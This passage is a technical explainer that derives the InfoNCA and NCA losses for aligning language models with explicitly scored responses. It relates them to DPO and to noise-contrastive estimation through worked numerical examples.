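# Noise-contrastive alignment with explicit reward labels: InfoNCA and NCA

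## Background: training a language model on scores and preferences

InfoNCA and NCA are two loss functions for fine-tuning a language model on responses that carry numerical scores. A loss function is a quantity that training reduces, and fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write fluent text. Chen, He and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced both losses in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024). InfoNCA extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on one preferred and one rejected response, to any number of scored responses. NCA uses the same data but treats each response separately, and Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps the probability of good responses from falling during training. The names come from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution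 by distinguishing its samples from noise. The A stands for alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend.

### Log-probabilities and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

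For long responses the product becomes very small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The short response above has log-probability ln 0.09 ≈ −2.41, and a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has log-probability −139. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the response is more likely.

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Its probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. Training starts from a reference model, $\mu(y|x)$, which is kept frozen for comparison. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for how good the response is. It can come from a person, another model acting as a grader, or an automatic check such as running a program against its tests.

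### Maximizing reward while staying close to the reference model

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why a policy should not be trained only to maximize its average reward. If one response scores higher than all others, the best policy puts all its probability on that response and never writes anything else. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have observed in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

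The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The reward temperature $\alpha$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

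This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into one. After division by $-\alpha$, the task is to minimize the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

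$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses:

| Response | $\mu$ | Reward | $\pi^*$ at α = 10 | $\pi^*$ at α = 1 | $\pi^*$ at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
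| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

A high temperature leaves the reference model almost as it was, and a low one moves nearly everything to the best response.

With three responses, $Z(x)$ is a sum of three terms. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it has about $10^{450}$ terms, each needing a reward, which is far too many to compute. $Z(x)$ can be estimated by sampling responses from the reference model and averaging $e^{r/\alpha}$, but the estimate is poor when the temperature is low. In the last column of the table, response C contributes 298 of the total of 315, and four samples from $\mu$ would miss C about two-thirds of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty of using the formula, which had been known for years,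 to the amount of computation needed to estimate $Z(x)$.

Reinforcement learning avoids the obstacle because it doesn't need an explicit formula for the solution. At each training step, the policy generates responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's weights. This works, but it requires handling several models at once and generating text during training.

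### From preferences to the DPO loss

Much of the data for this kind of training consists of comparisons. A rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say which of two answers is better. The standard bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which sets the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

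Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no prediction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero level of such a reward is arbitrary for each prompt. Comparisons can show that one response is better than another, but not whether either is good.

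Before DPO, the usual procedure had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by reading the solution $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

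The first term needs only two log-probabilities, which are easy to compute. The second contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

What remains is to put the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$. Define the implicit reward

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)},$$

which is positive when fine-tuning has made a response likelier than it was under the reference model and negative when it has made it less likely. Maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry then yields the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

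$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Preference data contain no numerical scores whose scale the implicit reward would have to match, so Rafailov and colleagues need only one constant, $\beta$. Chen and colleagues use two constants, $\alpha$ to divide the given rewards and $\beta$ to scale the implicit ones, and these can differ when the scores are explicit.

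Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −44 and the rejected one −39, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Later, the policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −42 and −40. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.1, their difference is 0.3, and the loss has dropped to 0.55. The loss falls even though the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one, because DPO measures changes relative to the reference model.

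If both responses had instead fallen, to −50 and −48, the difference would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.55. The formula doesn't prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely, which matters a good deal for NCA.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_l)-r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example, and close to zero once the policy has clearly separated the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one log-probability and lowered the other without this weight, their summarization model produced long strings of the word "when".

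They also prove that any reward function can be written as a log-ratio for some policy, up to a shift for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The Bradley-Terry assumption is less well justified. Real labels reflect fatigue, instructions and honest disagreement about values, and Zhao treats the logistic formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss.

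### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ through a cancellation that requires two responses and a preference between them. Statisticians already had a more general method for handling normalizing constants that can't be computed. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed learning an unknown distribution by training a classifier to separate its samples from artificial noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen worked out the theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012).

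Suppose a source emits the letters A, B and C with unknown probabilities. We draw 1,000 letters from it and 1,000 from a noise distribution we choose, then mix the two samples. A classifier then learns, for each letter, the probability that a copy of it came from the source.

| Letter | Noise probability | Copies from source | Copies from noise | Classifier's probability of "source" | Odds | Odds × noise probability |
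|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 700 | 500 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.25 | 200 | 250 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 100 | 250 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The odds are the ratio of the source distribution to the noise distribution. We know the noise distribution, so multiplying the odds by it recovers the source. For simplicity, the counts match the true probabilities exactly, whereas counts from real samples would vary around them. The last column sums to one even though we never normalized it.

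In general, with $p$ for the source, $q$ for the noise and equal numbers of samples from each, the ideal classifier is

$$P(\text{source}\,|\,y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right).$$

One replaces $p$ with a trainable model, which need not be normalized, and fits it by ordinary logistic regression. The model's normalizing constant becomes one more parameter to learn. Plain maximum likelihood would fail here because a free constant could grow without limit, raising the likelihood of the data as it grew. The noise samples prevent this. If the model overstated every probability in the table by a factor of ten, the classifier would assign a C a 0.80 chance of having come from the source, even though 250 of the 350 copies of C are noise, and the loss would be high.

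Noise-contrastive estimation recovers the right distribution given enough data, as long as the noise distribution covers everything the data source can produce. For good estimates from limited data, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that is easy to sample, has a log-density one can compute, and resembles the data, since a classifier learns little when the two are easy to tell apart. They also recommend using as many noise samples as the computer can handle.

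A reference model $\mu$ is well suited to serve as noise. It generates text on demand and gives exact log-probabilities. At moderate temperatures it also resembles the target $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ is only a reweighted version of $\mu$. Chen and colleagues therefore use $\mu$ as the noise and $\pi^*$ as the source.

### One true sample among K

A second form of the technique replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. Take $K$ candidates, of which one comes from the source and the rest from the noise, and train a model to pick out the true one. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named this loss InfoNCE and used it to learn representations of speech, images and text by predicting what comes next. With a positive score $f$ for each candidate, the loss is

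$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{f(y_{\text{true}})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(y_j)}.$$

The probability that candidate $i$ is the true one is proportional to $p(y_i)$ times the noise probabilities of all the other candidates. Dividing by the product of all $K$ noise probabilities and normalizing gives $p(y_i)/q(y_i)$ over the sum of this ratio across all candidates. The best score $f$ is therefore the ratio of source to noise probability, as in the binary form, but it is determined only up to a constant factor.

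If the three candidates are the letters A, B and C, their ratios of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 give probabilities of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15 of being the true sample. Multiplying all three ratios by a constant, such as ten, leaves these probabilities unchanged, though the same scaling made the binary classifier inaccurate. InfoNCE therefore determines only the relative sizes of the ratios, while binary noise-contrastive estimation also determines their absolute values. With two candidates, the InfoNCE probability reduces to $\sigma(\log f(y_1)-\log f(y_2))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log f$ as the reward.

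Learning the absolute level has a drawback for language models, because every prompt has its own normalizing constant $Z(x)$. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared the multiple-choice and binary forms for distributions that depend on an input. The multiple-choice form, which they trace to a 2016 language-modelling paper by Jozefowicz and colleagues, converges to the correct distribution even if the constant varies from input to input. The binary form is guaranteed to do so only if the model's score is flexible enough to absorb $\log Z(x)$ for every input, and the number of such conditions grows with the number of inputs. This requirement may be less demanding in practice than in theory. Mnih and Teh, who trained language models with the binary form in 2012, set all the constants to zero and reported that this worked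 well, though they offered no justification.

InfoNCA inherits the multiple-choice form and NCA the binary one, so the same trade between relative and absolute levels separates the two alignment losses.

### Several scored responses, one usable pair

By early 2024, some datasets had more than the two responses per prompt that DPO compares. In the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 graded four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The Nectar dataset, described in The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, has seven responses to each of 183,000 prompts. Most alignment datasets still held only pairs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but scoring saves more judgements as the number of responses grows. Grading seven responses takes seven judgements, while comparing every pair takes 21.

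The DPO loss takes one chosen and one rejected response, so the team behind the Zephyr chat model had to reduce UltraFeedback's four scored responses per prompt to two. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they kept the response with the highest GPT-4 score as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. This discards the remaining two responses and all the scores, so DPO treats a pair scored 9 and 8.5 the same as a pair scored 9 and 2. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still lists this reduced version among its datasets, with 61,100 training pairs.

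DPO can train on more than one pair per prompt. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt and turned them into all six possible pairs. Their appendix derives a version of the loss for full rankings of $K$ responses, based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to ordered lists. Both methods use every response, but they use the scores only to rank the responses, so a small difference in score counts the same as a large one.

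## InfoNCA: learning from several scored responses at once

InfoNCA's loss uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Chen and colleagues use the scores to calculate how likely each response is to be the one true sample in the multiple-choice form of noise-contrastive estimation.

### From scores to soft labels

Take a prompt $x$ and a set of $K$ responses. One of them, at a random position, comes from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the other $K-1$ come from the reference model $\mu$. As in InfoNCE, Bayes' rule gives the probability that response $i$ is the true sample as its ratio of source to noise probability, divided by the sum of all $K$ ratios:

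$$P(i\text{ is the true sample})=\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1+\dots+\rho_K},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi^*(y_i|x)}{\mu(y_i|x)}.$$

Since $\pi^*=\mu\,e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, each ratio equals $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

This operation, exponentiating a list of numbers and dividing each result by the total, is called the softmax. The $w_i$ are soft labels, which divide the credit among all the responses instead of naming one as correct, as a hard label would.

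We can check the formula on the earlier prompt with three possible responses, where A has reward 0 and probability 0.6 under $\mu$, and C has reward 2 and probability 0.1. At α = 1, $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities 0.28 and 0.34. If the set consists of A and C, the probability that A came from $\pi^*$ and C from $\mu$ is 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028, and the probability of the reverse is 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.204. The probability that C is the one from $\pi^*$ is therefore 0.204 / (0.028 + 0.204) ≈ 0.88, which matches the softmax of the rewards 0 and 2. The reference model generates A six times as often as C, but this doesn't affect the result.

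In the main text, Chen and colleagues write this probability as a softmax of the raw rewards, without α. This formula is correct only when α = 1. The proof in their appendix and their training loss both include α.

### The loss and its gradient

The policy makes its own guess about which response is the true one, using the implicit rewards $r_\theta$ in place of $r/\alpha$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+\dots+e^{r_\theta(x,y_K)}}.$$

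Maximum likelihood would raise $\log p$ for the true sample, averaged over many sets. The difficulty is that nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, since it is the policy that training is supposed to produce. Chen and colleagues therefore draw all $K$ responses from $\mu$ and correct for the difference with weights, a technique called importance sampling. A response that $\pi^*$ would write three times as often as $\mu$ counts three times. The weight is $\pi^*/\mu=e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, so the quantity to minimize is

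$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_K\sim\mu}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{Z(x)}\log p_i .$$

One intractable $Z(x)$ remains. Chen and colleagues estimate it by averaging $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ over the $K$ responses in the set. Each weight then equals $K$ times the soft label, and dropping the constant factor $K$ leaves the InfoNCA loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log p_i .$$

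This is the cross-entropy between the soft labels and the policy's predictions. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers. InfoNCE has the same form, but with one label equal to 1 and the rest 0, because the experimenter knows which sample is the true one.

The gradient is simple. The soft labels sum to one, so the loss equals $\log\sum_j e^{r_\theta(x,y_j)}-\sum_i w_i\,r_\theta(x,y_i)$, and differentiating with respect to one implicit reward gives

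$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y_i)}=p_i-w_i .$$

The gradient with respect to the response's log-probability is $\beta$ times as large. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises a response's log-probability if the soft label exceeds the predicted probability and lowers it if the soft label is smaller. The $K$ differences sum to zero because the $p_i$ and the $w_i$ each sum to one.

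### Four responses with rewards 9, 7, 6 and 3

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero. Each of the four responses has a predicted probability of 0.25, and the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 regardless of the explicit rewards. The table gives the soft labels at two temperatures and the direction of the first step, $w_i-p_i$, where a positive value means the response becomes more likely.

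| Reward | Soft label, α = 1 | First step, α = 1 | Soft label, α = 3.33 | First step, α = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.842 | +0.592 | 0.472 | +0.222 |
| 7 | 0.114 | −0.136 | 0.259 | +0.009 |
| 6 | 0.042 | −0.208 | 0.192 | −0.058 |
| 3 | 0.002 | −0.248 | 0.078 | −0.172 |

In the first step, a response gains if its soft label exceeds $1/K$. Here that takes a reward above about 7.8 at α = 1 and about 6.9 at α = 3.33, so the response with reward 7 loses in the first setting and gains in the second. The threshold approaches the average of the four rewards, 6.25, as α grows. It approaches the highest reward as α shrinks, until every other response loses.

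These numbers are only the direct push on each response. All four responses depend on the same model weights, so a training step that makes one response more likely can also make a similarly worded one more likely. The measured changes can therefore differ from the table.

Later steps can reverse the direction. Suppose that at α = 3.33 the policy has reached implicit rewards of 1.5, 0.3, −0.5 and −2.5. The predicted probabilities are now 0.69, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.01. The order is right, but the best response has more than its soft label of 0.47, so the next step lowers its implicit reward and raises the other three. Because the policy separates the responses too strongly, the loss is 1.38, almost as high as before training, when the policy did not separate them at all.

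As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 6, 4, 3 and 0 would produce the same table. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so a value of α chosen for scores from 0 to 10 doesn't carry over to scores from 0 to 100.

### The optimum and the lowest possible loss

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, arrive at InfoNCA by another route. They start with two distributions over the $K$ candidates, one from the given rewards and one from the implicit rewards, and minimize the KL divergence between them. This divergence and the cross-entropy differ by a term that training can't change:

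$$-\sum_i w_i\log p_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i w_i\log w_i}_{\text{entropy of the soft labels}}+\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence reaches zero when $p_i=w_i$ for every response. The loss then equals the entropy of the soft labels, which measures how evenly they spread their weight. Chen and colleagues write that the loss reaches 0 at the optimum, but this is true only of the divergence. In the four-response example, the lowest possible loss is 0.54 at α = 1 and 1.22 at α = 3.33. At the higher temperature, a perfect run would therefore lower the loss only from 1.39 to 1.22, and someone expecting it to approach zero would wrongly conclude that the model had learned almost nothing. Subtracting the entropy, which depends only on the rewards and α, leaves the divergence, which does go to zero.

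Two lists of numbers have the same softmax exactly when they differ by a constant. The condition $p_i=w_i$ therefore means

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}+C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards of the two best responses should differ by 2 at α = 1 and by 0.6 at α = 3.33.

According to the theorem of Chen and colleagues, a policy at this optimum equals $\pi^*$, provided that the model is flexible enough and the data unlimited. The theorem defines the policy as proportional to $\mu\,e^{r_\theta}$, which matches the implicit reward used in training only when $\beta=1$. For other values, putting $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ into the optimum gives

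$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)} .$$

The trained policy thus has the form of $\pi^*$ with temperature $\alpha\beta$. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if one response's reward is two points higher than another's, training should multiply its odds against the other by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, relative to the reference model. Zhu and colleagues divide the implicit reward by β before taking the softmax, which removes β from the product and leaves only one temperature to set.

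### Why two responses are enough

The optimum is exact for any $K$ of at least 2, even though the derivation uses an estimate of $Z(x)$ that is poor with so few samples.

The reason is that the error affects all responses in a set equally. Write $\hat{Z}$ for the average of $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ over the set. The exact weight of response $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{Z(x)}=K\,\frac{\hat{Z}}{Z(x)}\,w_i .$$

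A wrong estimate changes the whole set's weight but not the soft labels within it. Each set's loss is lowest when its predictions match its labels, and $r_\theta=r/\alpha+C(x)$ achieves this in every set at once. Any positive weighting of the sets therefore has the same optimum. Two responses are enough because pairs determine the difference between any two implicit rewards. With one response, the softmax is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the policy learns nothing.

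Ma and Collins proved the corresponding result for the multiple-choice form of noise-contrastive estimation, which converges to the right distribution with any number of noise samples. An older method with a similar objective, based on importance sampling, becomes unbiased only as the number of samples approaches infinity. More samples still make noise-contrastive estimation more precise, and its statistical error approaches that of maximum likelihood.

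Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of a larger $K$ to a better estimate of $Z(x)$. That explanation applies mainly to real policies, which can't match the labels in every set, so the compromise they reach depends on how the sets are weighted. The exact objective would give more weight to a set full of high-reward responses than to a set of poor ones, but InfoNCA doesn't. A larger set also lets a single training step compare more responses.

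The argument also doesn't require the responses to come from $\mu$. In UltraFeedback, several other language models wrote the answers, so the data don't consist of one sample from $\pi^*$ among samples from $\mu$. The loss on each set is still minimized when the implicit rewards match the scores. The source of the responses affects which comparisons the policy is trained on, and the policy has to generalize from those to everything else it might write.

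### Contrastive energy prediction and other forerunners

Some of the same researchers had used this cross-entropy a year earlier for diffusion models, which generate images or robot actions by removing noise in many small steps. To steer such a model toward samples with low energy, where energy is a score that works like a negative reward, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on sets of $K$ noisy samples, with labels computed from the energies of the clean originals. Steering uses only the slope of the network's output. Adding an unknown constant to the output doesn't change its slope, so relative values are enough. They proved that the slope is exactly right for every $K$ above 1.

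Lu and colleagues' proof covers labels of the form $e^{-\beta\mathcal{E}}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the energy and β an inverse temperature. Such labels have no upper limit, and one extreme energy can destabilize training, so in practice they divided each label by the sum over the set, as InfoNCA does. They warned that this could bias the result and recommended a large $K$.

The bias arises because the network receives only the noisy sample, which could have come from many clean originals with different energies. Averaging the labels after the division gives a different result from averaging them before it. InfoNCA avoids this problem when each response has one fixed score, because the policy evaluates the same text that the grader scored. The problem returns if the grader would give the same response a 7 one day and an 8 another.

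Contrastive energy prediction worked well in simulated robot control. It averaged 78.3 points on a group of maze tasks with an ant-like robot, against 74.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. That method used a network to guide a frozen generator. InfoNCA instead uses DPO's implicit reward, so the language model itself is the classifier and needs no guide when generating text.

The form of the loss is older still. *Learning to Rank*, a paper on document retrieval, proposed training on whole lists instead of pairs and introduced a "top one probability", the chance that an item belongs in first place. Its method, ListNet, turns relevance labels and model scores into two distributions over the list and minimizes the cross-entropy between them. InfoNCA does the same with rewards and log probability ratios, with the added justification that the loss's optimum solves the KL-penalized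 reward problem.

### DPO as a limiting case

With two responses, let $d=r_w-r_l$ be the chosen response's lead in reward and $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ its lead in implicit reward. The InfoNCA loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sigma(d/\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\big(1-\sigma(d/\alpha)\big)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

As α approaches zero, $\sigma(d/\alpha)$ approaches 1 for any positive lead. The second term vanishes, and the first becomes the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. In the gradient, $w-p$ for the chosen response becomes $1-\sigma(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$, the weight that DPO puts on each pair. When the data contain preferences but no scores, the size of $d$ is unknown, and Chen and colleagues treat InfoNCA and DPO as the same method.

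Away from the limit, the soft labels depend on how far apart the scores are. At α = 1, a pair scored 9 and 8.5 has soft labels of 0.62 and 0.38, while a pair scored 9 and 2 has labels of 0.999 and 0.001. The loss on the first pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.5, and it rises if they differ by more. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap in implicit rewards grows, however slight the difference in quality.

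The default α in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, 0.01, is very close to the limit. When the better of two responses leads by half a point, the other receives only about $2\times10^{-22}$ of the weight. At that setting, almost the only difference between InfoNCA and DPO is the number of responses compared. Tied scores are an exception, because two responses that share the highest score each receive half the weight.

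With more than two responses, the limit is $-\log p_{\text{best}}$, where $p_{\text{best}}$ is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce likelihood for a full ranking. This limit ignores the order of the remaining responses. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the loss to the whole ranking for image generators. It computes the soft-label cross-entropy for first place among all the images, then for second place among those that remain, and so on. This loss also reduces to DPO with two images and a temperature near zero.

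### What the loss leaves undetermined

The optimum determines the differences between the implicit rewards for a prompt but not the constant $C(x)$, because adding the same number to all $K$ implicit rewards changes neither the predictions nor the loss.

In theory, the constant $C(x)$ is determined by the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one satisfies this requirement when written as a log-ratio. For InfoNCA, the requirement would set $C(x)$ to $-\beta\log\sum_y\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$, but only if training covered every response the model could write. A real dataset has only $K$ responses per prompt, and the policy can keep its probabilities summing to one by moving probability to or from text outside the data.

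The three-response prompt shows how much freedom this leaves. Let α and β be 1, and suppose the dataset contains only B, with reward 1, and C, with reward 2. The loss is lowest when C's implicit reward exceeds B's by exactly 1. Both policies in the table satisfy this:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (not in the data) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
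| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The first policy is $\pi^*$. The second gives both trained responses much lower probability than the reference model does, and it generates the worst response 92 percent of the time. Its implicit rewards for B and C are −2 and −1, compared with 0.23 and 1.23 for the first policy, but both policies have the same loss.

In practice, training starts from the reference model and proceeds in small steps, so it may not end near the second policy, but the loss doesn't prevent a drift toward it. Wang and colleagues observed such a drift while training an image generator with their ranking version. Scores on the target task rose, but image quality got worse. The likelihood of the best image in each group fell, though more slowly than that of the worst. To counter this, they added a term that trains the generator directly on the best image.

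## NCA: judging each response on its own

NCA uses the same data, reference model and implicit reward as InfoNCA, but its loss replaces the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question about one response at a time. This gives every implicit reward a definite target, which removes the free constant $C(x)$ that allows all the responses in a set to lose probability together.

### Guessing where a response came from

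Suppose a coin toss decides whether a response comes from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ or from the reference model $\mu$. A classifier sees the prompt and the response and estimates the probability that the source was $\pi^*$. This is the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation, with $\pi^*$ as the source and $\mu$ as the noise, so the ideal classifier is

$$P(\pi^*\,|\,x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)+\mu(y|x)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x)\right).$$

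In the earlier example with three responses, C has probability 0.34 under $\pi^*$ at α = 1 and 0.10 under $\mu$. A sample of C therefore came from $\pi^*$ with probability 0.34 / 0.44 ≈ 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.56 for B and 0.32 for A.

The partition function is still in the formula. It cancels in InfoNCA because all $K$ candidates answer the same prompt, but it doesn't cancel for a single response. The reward alone therefore can't determine whether the response is more likely under $\pi^*$ or $\mu$. At α = 1, a response with reward 1 is more likely under $\pi^*$ if nearly all responses to the prompt score 0, but more likely under $\mu$ if nearly all score 2.

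### Absorbing the partition function

To train the policy as this classifier, Chen and colleagues put $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. If they wrote the policy as $\mu\,e^{r_\theta}$ divided by its own normalizing constant, the classifier would need that constant, which is another sum over every possible response. They therefore drop the division and define

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mu(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}.$$

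The implicit reward must now include the negative logarithm of the constant. The classifier's estimate then simplifies to $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))$, which requires only the log-probabilities of one response under two models.

Probabilities must sum to one, so the definition is valid only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)}\big]=1 .$$

This condition is called self-normalization, a term from earlier work on word prediction, where skipping the division by a sum over a large vocabulary saves time. *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling* (Goldberger and Melamud, 2018) analyzes why models trained by noise-contrastive estimation tend to have this property.

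A language model satisfies the condition automatically when β = 1. The implicit reward is then $\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$, so $\mu\,e^{r_\theta}$ is the policy, whose probabilities sum to one because the network applies a softmax at every token. This holds for every prompt and throughout training, but not in general for other values of β.

The condition also implies that the implicit rewards can't all be positive. Their average over responses sampled from the reference model $\mu$ equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Responses sampled from the reference model therefore lose log-probability on average during fine-tuning under any loss function, and the choice of loss can only influence which responses lose it.

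### The loss and its optimum

Maximum likelihood for the two-source game means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y)).$$

The first term rewards the classifier for recognizing responses from $\pi^*$, and the second for recognizing responses from $\mu$. As in InfoNCA, Chen and colleagues replace the samples from $\pi^*$ with samples from $\mu$, each weighted by the ratio $\rho=\pi^*/\mu=e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$:

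$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho\,\log\sigma(r_\theta)+\log\sigma(-r_\theta)\big].$$

To find the optimum, consider one response. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_\theta$ to zero gives $\rho\,\sigma(-r_\theta)=\sigma(r_\theta)$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$, the solution is $e^{r_\theta}=\rho$, or

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x).$$

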